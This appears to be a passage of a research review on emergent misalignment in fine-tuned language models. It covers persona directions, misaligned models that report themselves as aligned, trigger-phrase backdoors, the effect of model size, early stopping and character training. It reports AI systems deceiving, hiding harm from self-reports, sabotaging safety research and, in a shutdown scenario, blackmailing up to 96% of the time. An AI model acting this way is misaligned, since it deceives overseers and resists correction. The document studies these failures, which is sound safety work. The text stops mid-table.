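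Fine-tuning seems to use these existing directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation in four open models and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also traces emergent misalignment in Qwen 2.5 models to a persona direction.

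Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the human-written documents that relate to these features. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. The persona selection model offers a natural explanation. Speech in the training data is evidence about the character who is speaking, so a villain's speech in a novel becomes evidence about the Assistant only when the same content appears in the Assistant's replies.

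Nadaf tested whether a model needs such directions to become misaligned. Before any harmful training, he had Qwen 2.5 14B read identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in the model's internal state had to come from the description of the speaker. The directions he found in four subjects overlapped far more than chance.

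When Nadaf blocked the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have prevented that learning altogether rather than only stopping the behaviour from generalising. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned was more informative, because it raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

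### Not the same direction every time

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, then gave them 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training examples in the original model's internal space. The researchers deny that the model simply becomes an evil character. The average correlation between distance and harm was −.73. It is this strong partly because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer that worked best, so harm on any single prompt is harder to predict.

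Changing the form of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, also cut misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the internal misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity .77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

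Li and colleagues then prompted the original models to be evil. The correlation between harm and distance from the training data now averaged −.08, and they conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from a change of persona. But the correlation was −.66 in one model and +.69 in another, so harm was still strongly related to distance in those two models, in opposite directions. The results rule out an evil character that appears equally in every situation, but they are compatible with a bad character that appears more in situations resembling its training, which would be an if-then profile.

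### When the characters themselves blur

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to portray different characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the internal representations that distinguish personas deteriorate. The persona selection model instead describes a change in which character the model portrays.

They tested this with the measures of within-persona stability (R) and persona susceptibility (S) described earlier. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B answered the 30 moral questions as each of 100 personas before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

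R fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The spread of repeated answers thus grew to roughly four times its original size with insecure code and two and a half times with secure code. Much of the lost stability therefore comes from fine-tuning in general.

Fine-tuning on insecure code also made the answers vary by larger amounts. Answers that varied usually moved by one point on the 0-to-5 scale after training on secure code, but often by two or more after insecure code. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest answers to the same question under the same persona were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 question-persona combinations after insecure code, compared with two combinations after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

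S rose by 70% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the answers also moved to the ends of the scale. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Two personas who mildly disagree at 2 and 3 end up further apart if the model can only express their views as 0 and 5. A high S after fine-tuning can therefore come from cruder characters rather than better role-play, so S alone is a poor measure of how well a model plays its characters.

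General loss of ability doesn't explain these results in GPT-4o. It did not do detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and it answered all 300 questions correctly when it had to give a number from a table in the same answer format. A personality questionnaire showed similar changes. The evidence from Qwen3 235B is less clear, because its answers to open questions became much less coherent even after training on secure code.

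Costa and Vicente also recorded Qwen3 235B's internal state under 1,000 personas. They measured how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. PR is 4 if four directions have equal variance, and about 1.06 if one has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each. Moving every persona the same distance in a dark direction would leave PR unchanged, so a fall in PR can't come from such a shift alone.

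In the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than with secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was only about half a point. There was also only one training run for each kind of code, so the result is modest support for collapse.

A shift towards a darker persona and a collapse of personas can happen together. The probability of a harmful answer is a sum over the characters c that the model might be playing:

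P(harm) = Σ P(c) × P(harm | c)

Suppose a model plays the Assistant 99% of the time and a villain 1% of the time. The Assistant gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and the villain does so 90% of the time, so about 1% of all answers are harmful. Fine-tuning could raise this to 20% by making the model play the villain 22% of the time, with both characters unchanged. It could also make the characters more alike, until the Assistant itself gives harmful answers 19% of the time. Smaller changes of both kinds could together have the same result.

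These possibilities call for different remedies. If the Assistant is intact but the model plays it less often, a few good examples could bring it back, as in the experiment with 120 examples of secure code. If the model can no longer keep its characters apart, restoring good answers might leave the characters blurred. Costa and Vicente suggest repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep its original answers under each persona. If the Assistant still turned bad, that would mean its character can shift without the model losing the distinctions between personas.

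When given no persona, most of the models trained on insecure code rated all five moral values highly, including care and fairness. The original models gave those two low ratings when told to play toxic characters. The researchers see this as further evidence that the fine-tuned models' moral profiles collapsed. But it is weak evidence about which character a model has become, because a model may endorse care and fairness on a questionnaire and still act badly.

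### Whether the bad character is consistent

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, compared what misaligned models say about themselves with what they do. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful examples, asked each resulting model 350 questions, and had it choose whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a description of a misaligned one. The table also shows how often at least one of a model's ten answers to a question was harmful.

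| Training data | Harmful in at least one of ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All six models behaved badly. The first three also described themselves as bad, a combination Weckauff and colleagues call a coherent persona. The other three had an inverted persona, meaning that they always identified with the aligned system despite their behavior.

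The models' recognition of their own answers followed the same pattern. When shown one of its real answers and an invented one, the financial model picked its own 99% of the time if that answer was very harmful, but it tended to pick the invented one if its own was harmless. The insecure-code model recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. Anyone who relied on self-reports would have wrongly judged three of the six models to be harmless.

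Weckauff and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject of the training data. But all three datasets that produced coherent personas came from one research team, and the other three came from elsewhere, so how the examples were written could also explain the difference. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split on two of the tasks, so the split is less likely to be peculiar to the Qwen model.

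Even the coherent personas did not behave badly every time. All six models gave harmful answers to more questions over ten tries than in a single try. If a model had a 21% chance of giving a harmful answer on every try, it would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries on about 90% of questions. A high figure over ten tries can therefore come from a model that is harmless most of the time, and testing each question only once can miss a problem that users would meet regularly.

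Training a model more directly on a character produces broader effects. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, each in the voice of an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers about one subject and tested them on the others, and the traits carried over. Training on evil answers left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while training on merely incorrect advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment.

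Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a stable change in disposition rather than corrupted knowledge. This is a reasonable reading of their experiment, but their training examples displayed the evil character openly, so the models had less to infer. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice alone, and this difference may be related to model size. The three subjects are also all kinds of advice, so the experiment is a fairly easy test of whether character stays consistent across situations.

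They also trained models on 500 harmful examples whose prompts began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless examples without it. The models then showed the bad trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all otherwise. This is an extreme if-then profile. Someone who knows the trigger can easily predict the bad behaviour, but ordinary testing would find almost none of it.

### What personas may leave out

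Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that a fine-tuned model is still only predicting text in light of new evidence. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. The model then continued the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one case it gave an 88% chance to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave each result about 50%.

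Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote outside the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other characters, or the model itself may have acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

They also describe how a model could deceive without any of its characters lying. Suppose it can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob is honest because he doesn't know about them, but the system as a whole has misled the user, and examining the character of Alice or Bob would not reveal the deception.

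A critic makes a broader objection in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*. The critic accepts that the persona selection model is roughly true of current systems, but points out that a reasoning model also generates several answers, compares them and picks one. A persona can influence which answers the model considers and which it prefers, but the search is not part of any character. Heavy reinforcement learning strengthens whatever search earns reward. The critic expects this training to eventually produce systems far more capable than any character in the training text, with no guarantee that they would extend the Assistant's values in the way people want.

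One reply to the post is that the motivations strengthened during post-training would mostly persist as the model became more capable. The greater danger would then be a character that had only appeared good and behaved differently once it had power.

Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they fully explain that behaviour or will remain a good explanation. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could give models goals that belong to no persona. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but the researchers' impression is that personas did not become a worse guide to behaviour that year.

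## Whether larger models resist misaligning fine-tuning

Studies that fine-tune models of different sizes on the same harmful data have not found that larger models reliably resist it. Several found that larger models were affected more, and others found no clear relation with size. Such experiments are needed because Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether a larger model's character is harder or easier to corrupt.

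### The widest comparison

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and fine-tuned copies of the same models on secure code as a control. The open models had between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They repeated the procedure with a different random seed for all but one of the open models.

To test the models outside coding, the researchers wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The wording didn't encourage harmful endings. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening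 the person with a gun.

The table shows the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average score after fine-tuning on insecure code. Taking the difference removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code would do. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06† | 4.42† |
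| DeepSeek V3.1, base version | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29† |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 1.02† | 1.21† |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06† |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37† |
| Qwen3 30B, base version | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00† |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
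| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 8 billion | 0.07 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which an outside estimate puts at about 200 billion, also became misaligned, with a difference of 2.38. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show larger differences (r = .67, p = .012).

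Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before insecure code can misalign it. The results in the table fit a trend better than a threshold at 200 billion parameters. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a difference of 0.99 in its first run, almost the same as Qwen3 235B's 1.02, though Llama's difference narrowly missed significance (p = .051). Averaged over both runs, Llama's difference was larger than Qwen3's.

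The trend depends on the largest models. The correlation between the logarithm of the parameter count and the average of the two runs is about .75 for all 13 models, slightly above the published figure. For the nine models below 200 billion parameters, it is about .34, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models.

A model's size also depends on which parameters we count. Schreiber and Goldstein count all of them, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 37 billion and 22 billion respectively. If we count only those, both models are smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, which did not become misaligned.

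The researchers repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and this time all 12 models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. Model size correlated with the damage at r = .90. But many of the unfinished sentences concern safety and harm, as did the medical advice, so the correlation may be partly due to larger models learning the bad advice better. The correlation was .72 on TruthfulQA, which overlaps less with the training data and tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs.

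### A longer fall from a higher start

Models that scored higher before fine-tuning lost more points when trained on insecure code (r = −.60), and this held after the researchers controlled for size. But a model's starting score did not predict the difference between its versions trained on insecure and secure code (r = −.15), so the larger losses are not good evidence that a better character makes a model easier to corrupt.

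Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Model A's score falls from 9 to 5 after fine-tuning on insecure code and from 9 to 7 after fine-tuning on secure code. Model B's score falls from 7 to 5 after insecure code and stays at 7 after secure code. Model A's score falls twice as far as Model B's after insecure code, but each model scores two points lower after insecure code than after secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein accept that their result may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general.

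The scoring alone would also produce some of the correlation. A model that starts near the top of the scale has more room to fall, and one that got a high first score partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time even if the model hasn't changed.

### Whether stopping early protects a model

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code became significantly misaligned only after learning most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model repeatedly during a run of about 40 training steps, with 128 examples per step. For each of the seven insecure-code runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. On average, these versions had already learned 93% of what the model would eventually learn about writing insecure code, and in five of the seven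 runs the figure was at least 90%.

Training had to stop at step 8 in both DeepSeek V3.1 runs, after about 1,000 examples, and at steps 24 and 12 in the Qwen3 235B runs. For the three base models that became misaligned in one run, it could continue until between steps 28 and 36. The models that were most reliably affected therefore also had to be stopped earliest, although their learning rates differed, so one step wasn't the same amount of training for each.

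The 93% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and choosing the latest passing version from several saved ones favours a version that passed by luck.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy. The versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B trained on insecure and secure code began to differ in broad misalignment after about 40 training steps. The model had started to learn the coding habit before then, but it kept improving at it afterwards. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. These results suggest that protecting a model's character usually means giving up some of the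 narrow learning.

Limiting misalignment can require only a small loss of the skill being trained. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of the coding skill, and misalignment fell by 76.5%. When models were trained on medical advice, however, misalignment appeared after the training loss had completed only about 39% of its fall on average, and no model could complete 90% of the fall without becoming misaligned.

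Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. The researchers gave the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as one telling them to be evil. With the evil prompt, DeepSeek V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to its secure-code version (36%) than to its fully trained insecure-code version (74%). But across three such prompts, Qwen3 235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to its fully trained insecure-code version (52–53%) and well above its secure-code version (21–27%).

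### Smaller models and other data

Other researchers have studied smaller models, with mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found less misalignment in the larger ones. The correlation had a magnitude of .63 but was not significant (p = .07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real relation. Misalignment was also low in all the models tested, so a few stray answers could have changed their ranking.

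Turner and colleagues (2025) got much stronger effects from models in the same size range. According to Betley and colleagues, Turner's team fine-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and as many as 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. A model therefore doesn't need 200 billion parameters to become misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

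The Qwen3 models allow the most direct comparison of fine-tuning datasets. Chua and colleagues (2025) found that after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 42% of Qwen3 32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 0–9% of Qwen3 8B's. Fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code had no such effect. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained both sizes on examples of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task). The effect was weak, but stronger in the 32B model.

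A single threshold in model size can't explain why the same 32B model went from 0% to 42% when the data changed. Each dataset could still have its own threshold, with blatantly bad advice affecting small models and subtle flaws in code affecting only large ones. A model's familiarity with the material may matter too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. Schreiber and Goldstein's result for Llama 3.1 70B is a partial exception.

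The choice of test also affects how resistant small models look. When Betley and colleagues asked their questions in a Python template, misaligned answers became more common in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs on insecure code, compared with seven for the unfinished sentences. Both versions of Llama 3.1 8B became less truthful.

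Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, varied the data much more widely. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, using the same learning rate for all of them, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

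where r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a Δ of .50, because it uses up half of the remaining room. A rise from 10% to 30% gives only .22.

| Model | Average shift | Change in coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | .565 | −23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .306 | −11 points |
| Qwen3 8B | .236 | −27 points |
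| Gemma 3 12B | .220 | −14 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | .217 | −17 points |
| Qwen3 32B | .197 | −13 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | .079 | −1 point |
| Qwen3.8 27B | .001 | 0 points |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, and the rank correlation in this table is about −.12. Comparisons within model families also show no clear relation. The two Gemma 3 models were affected about equally, and Qwen3 32B was slightly less affected than Qwen3 8B, the reverse of what Chua and colleagues found with medical advice. Qwen3 8B also produced many more incoherent answers after fine-tuning. The researchers excluded these, so the 8B model's score is based on a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers.

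The two newest models were the least affected, but this may not reflect progress. Qwen3.8 27B has an unusual architecture, and the low-rank adaptation (LoRA) used for fine-tuning changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had less effect on it. Also, each combination of model and dataset had only one run, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much two runs can differ.

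Domingues and colleagues found no size effect, and their choice of test probably doesn't explain why. Their models rank in nearly the same order on the eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment (ρ = .88). The range of sizes they tested is a better explanation, because their largest model has 70 billion parameters and Schreiber and Goldstein's data also show no clear trend below 200 billion. Most of the results that do show a size effect among smaller models come from fine-tuning on bad advice, so the effect at those sizes may be specific to that kind of data.

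### Realignment and the length of answers

A model's vulnerability to misaligning fine-tuning matters less if the model recovers after a few good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the safe and risky answers the same length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. The model may have learned to write long answers, which happened to be safer, without much change in its character.

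This weakens any claim that large models' vulnerability is harmless because they recover quickly. It doesn't affect the correlation between size and severity, because Schreiber and Goldstein did not realign their models and Rao and colleagues tested only one size. The recovery of GPT-4o after about 120 examples of secure code needs the same check for length. Comparisons between harmful and harmless training data could have a similar problem if the two sets differ in length or style as well as content.

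### A pull back towards pre-training

An older theory predicts that larger models lose their alignment faster. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They treat training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

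size of dataset 1 × change in fit 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit 2

If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, a small disturbance changes the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. The researchers compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches further. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, so it leaves out the order of training, which matters a great deal in fine-tuning.

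Researchers found that training Llama models back to an earlier stage of alignment gave a lower loss than training them forward. They also trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on up to 2,000 bad ones. The models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster.

The evidence on size comes from three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones declined faster at first and then more slowly. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity increases with size, but leave a quantitative test to future work. A faster decline could also mean larger models learn faster from any examples, good or bad. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the model was becoming more like its base version or more like the bad examples.

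Later work has mostly built on the size result without testing it on larger models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats it as background for a method of choosing safer training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, revise the theory itself. They split the change in alignment into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current answers. In the simplest case the rebound is

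−a × Σpᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σqⱼ²

Here a is the probability of an aligned answer, pᵢ is the probability that the next word is i if the answer will be aligned, and qⱼ is the probability that it is j if the answer will be misaligned. If a is 0.9 and four words are equally likely in either case, both sums are .25 and the rebound is −.20. If every aligned answer starts with the same word, the first sum rises to 1 and the rebound becomes −.875. So a model that has learned one stock response is easier to push away from it than a model with many good responses.

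Experiments that varied the diversity of the training data were consistent with this. If larger models answer more uniformly when a question is repeated, that consistency could make their alignment less durable, though Huang and colleagues did not compare model sizes.

They also found that a model that had lost its alignment regained it faster than it had first learned it. Earlier alignment must therefore leave a trace that later training doesn't erase, which a simple return to pre-training would not explain. Elasticity also doesn't explain emergent misalignment well, because Betley and colleagues misaligned the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B by fine-tuning it on insecure code, and a base model has no alignment to lose.

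### Why size might matter

Larger models may be better at inferring what kind of character would write the training examples. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes this as fairly advanced reasoning that would be surprising in weak models. The results for different training data fit this explanation. Almost any reader can tell that reckless medical advice comes from a bad adviser, and this data affected every model, while insecure code requires the reader to notice the flaw and wonder why nobody mentioned it. The implied intention behind insecure code also had a large effect on GPT-4o's behaviour but no visible effect on that of Qwen 2.5 14B.

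The .90 correlation for medical advice is harder to explain this way, because inference should matter less when the bad character is obvious. A more direct test would be to train models of many sizes on the same flawed code, presented either as ordinary help or as material for a security course. If inference is responsible, the difference in misalignment between the two versions should grow with model size.

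Capacity alone is a weaker explanation. Models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters can become misaligned, so small models evidently have enough capacity to learn a bad character. Extra capacity could even help a model keep a harmful habit from generalizing by storing it as an exception. Small models might still learn the insecure coding habit less strongly. Schreiber and Goldstein measure progress relative to what each model finally learned, so 100% can mean a strong habit in one model and a weak one in another. Comparing models that write insecure code equally often would control for this difference.

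Alignment could also be more concentrated in larger models, so that damage in one place affects many kinds of behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that alignment depends on a small set of directions in a model's parameters. Training on an unrelated task hardly moves the model along these directions at first, so it looks safe, but it can move the model along them later. This would fit the late appearance of misalignment. However, the theory doesn't establish that alignment is more concentrated in larger models, and the evidence from base models counts against this explanation. In a test that placed the questions inside a web program, the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B gave more misaligned answers than the post-trained version, although the researchers warn that some of these were hard to distinguish from insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein's 70-billion-parameter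 base model became misaligned, but the post-trained version did not. In DeepSeek V3.1, however, the damage was about twice as large in the post-trained version as in the base version.

Differences in training recipe probably account for part of the apparent size effect. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate by rules of thumb, and their GPT-4o experiment shows how much the learning rate can matter. Domingues and colleagues used one rate for all models and found no size effect. This comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the same rate can change one model much more than another. The data format, which Li and colleagues found to matter, may also suit some models better than others.

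Better inference and uneven recipes are the most plausible of these explanations, and both could be right. Neither implies that misalignment must keep increasing with size. Changing the recipe might make a large model safer to fine-tune, but if inference is responsible, developers would also have to control what the fine-tuning examples imply about the Assistant.

### The strongest models

Misalignment increases most clearly with capability in OpenAI's models. Betley and colleagues found that after training on insecure code, GPT-4o mini gave almost no misaligned answers, while GPT-4o gave them about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 50%. GPT-4.1 was also more affected than GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o, so the increase between those two may not come from size.

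Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the strongest models of 2026. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model that users could fine-tune through OpenAI's public interface. Anthropic and Google don't offer comparable access, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. Recent open models such as Gemma 4 31B are much easier to test, but they are far smaller than the models in which fine-tuning on insecure code had a consistent effect.

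There is also no general law for extrapolating to larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned training data, but that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was unrelated to size between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the paper's own study of text classifiers, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The study tested defences against hostile inputs, and resistance to fine-tuning could scale quite differently.

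Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on the original discovery with Betley, discussed the question in an interview with Qureshi (2026). According to the published summary, stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. In the interview, Evans said more cautiously that the relation with model strength is not well understood, partly because misalignment is hard to characterise, but that bigger models don't seem to avoid the problem.

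Evans was more confident that misalignment in a stronger model would have worse effects. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. When researchers then used it on a real codebase for safety research, it made a reasonably competent attempt to sabotage the work. Evans doubted that a weaker model would show this behavior, because it couldn't help much with the code.

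## Training a character that holds

Larger models don't reliably resist misaligning fine-tuning, so developers who want a good character to last have to train for it. The character should carry over to situations the training didn't cover and survive later training that rewards something else. Most studies have tested only whether character carries over.

### Writing a character into a model

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use but don't fully disclose. They trained 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a secretly malicious one, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

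The method begins with writing a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the intended character. The constitution for a humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next step is distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the small model to favour the larger model's answer over its own. For each pair of answers, it mainly reduces

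−log σ(β × (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Δ₊ is how much training has raised the log probability of the in-character answer, and Δ₋ is the same for the model's old answer. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 when Δ₊ exceeds Δ₋ by 10, and to 0.05 when the gap is 30, so training changes the model less as its preference for the in-character answer grows. The small model's prompt never includes the constitution, so the model has to learn the character as its default.

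In the last step, introspection, the distilled model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides in character. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000. This is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one text, for example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant explained its name as short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

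To test whether the new character persisted, the researchers had the original model answer a question in its ordinary voice, then asked the trained model to continue with "Tell me more". A classifier guessed which of the 11 characters wrote the second reply. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a character's replies that it found with the share of its guesses that were right, and has a maximum of 1.

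| Model | Distillation only | Distillation and introspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .79 | .95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .66 | .86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .84 | .95 |

Introspection cut the shortfall by more than half in each model. The trained characters were also generally more robust than prompted ones when a user told the model to stop role-playing.

These tests measure manner more than values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own tone. A classifier can recognise sarcasm from one reply, but to recognise honesty it would have to know whether the reply was true. A single reply in the old voice also puts much less pressure on the character than fine-tuning does.

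Another experiment gives more evidence of how broadly the character changed. Maiya and colleagues had each model adopt one of two traits from a list of about 150 without saying which, and a judge model inferred the choice from its reply. The constitutions describe only the desired traits, but the trained models also avoided the opposite ones. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated at .44 before training and .87 after training on the loving constitution.

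None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters. Sturgeon and colleagues later used the method on Llama 3.3 70B, which defended its character's false beliefs more often than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 did.

### Reasons, documents and stories

Anthropic found that the good character its Claude 4 models showed in chats did not carry over to work with tools. In one fictional test, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model discovers an affair it could use for blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

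In the longer *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats. They think that when the training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good character was partly tied to the name.

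The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each one, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
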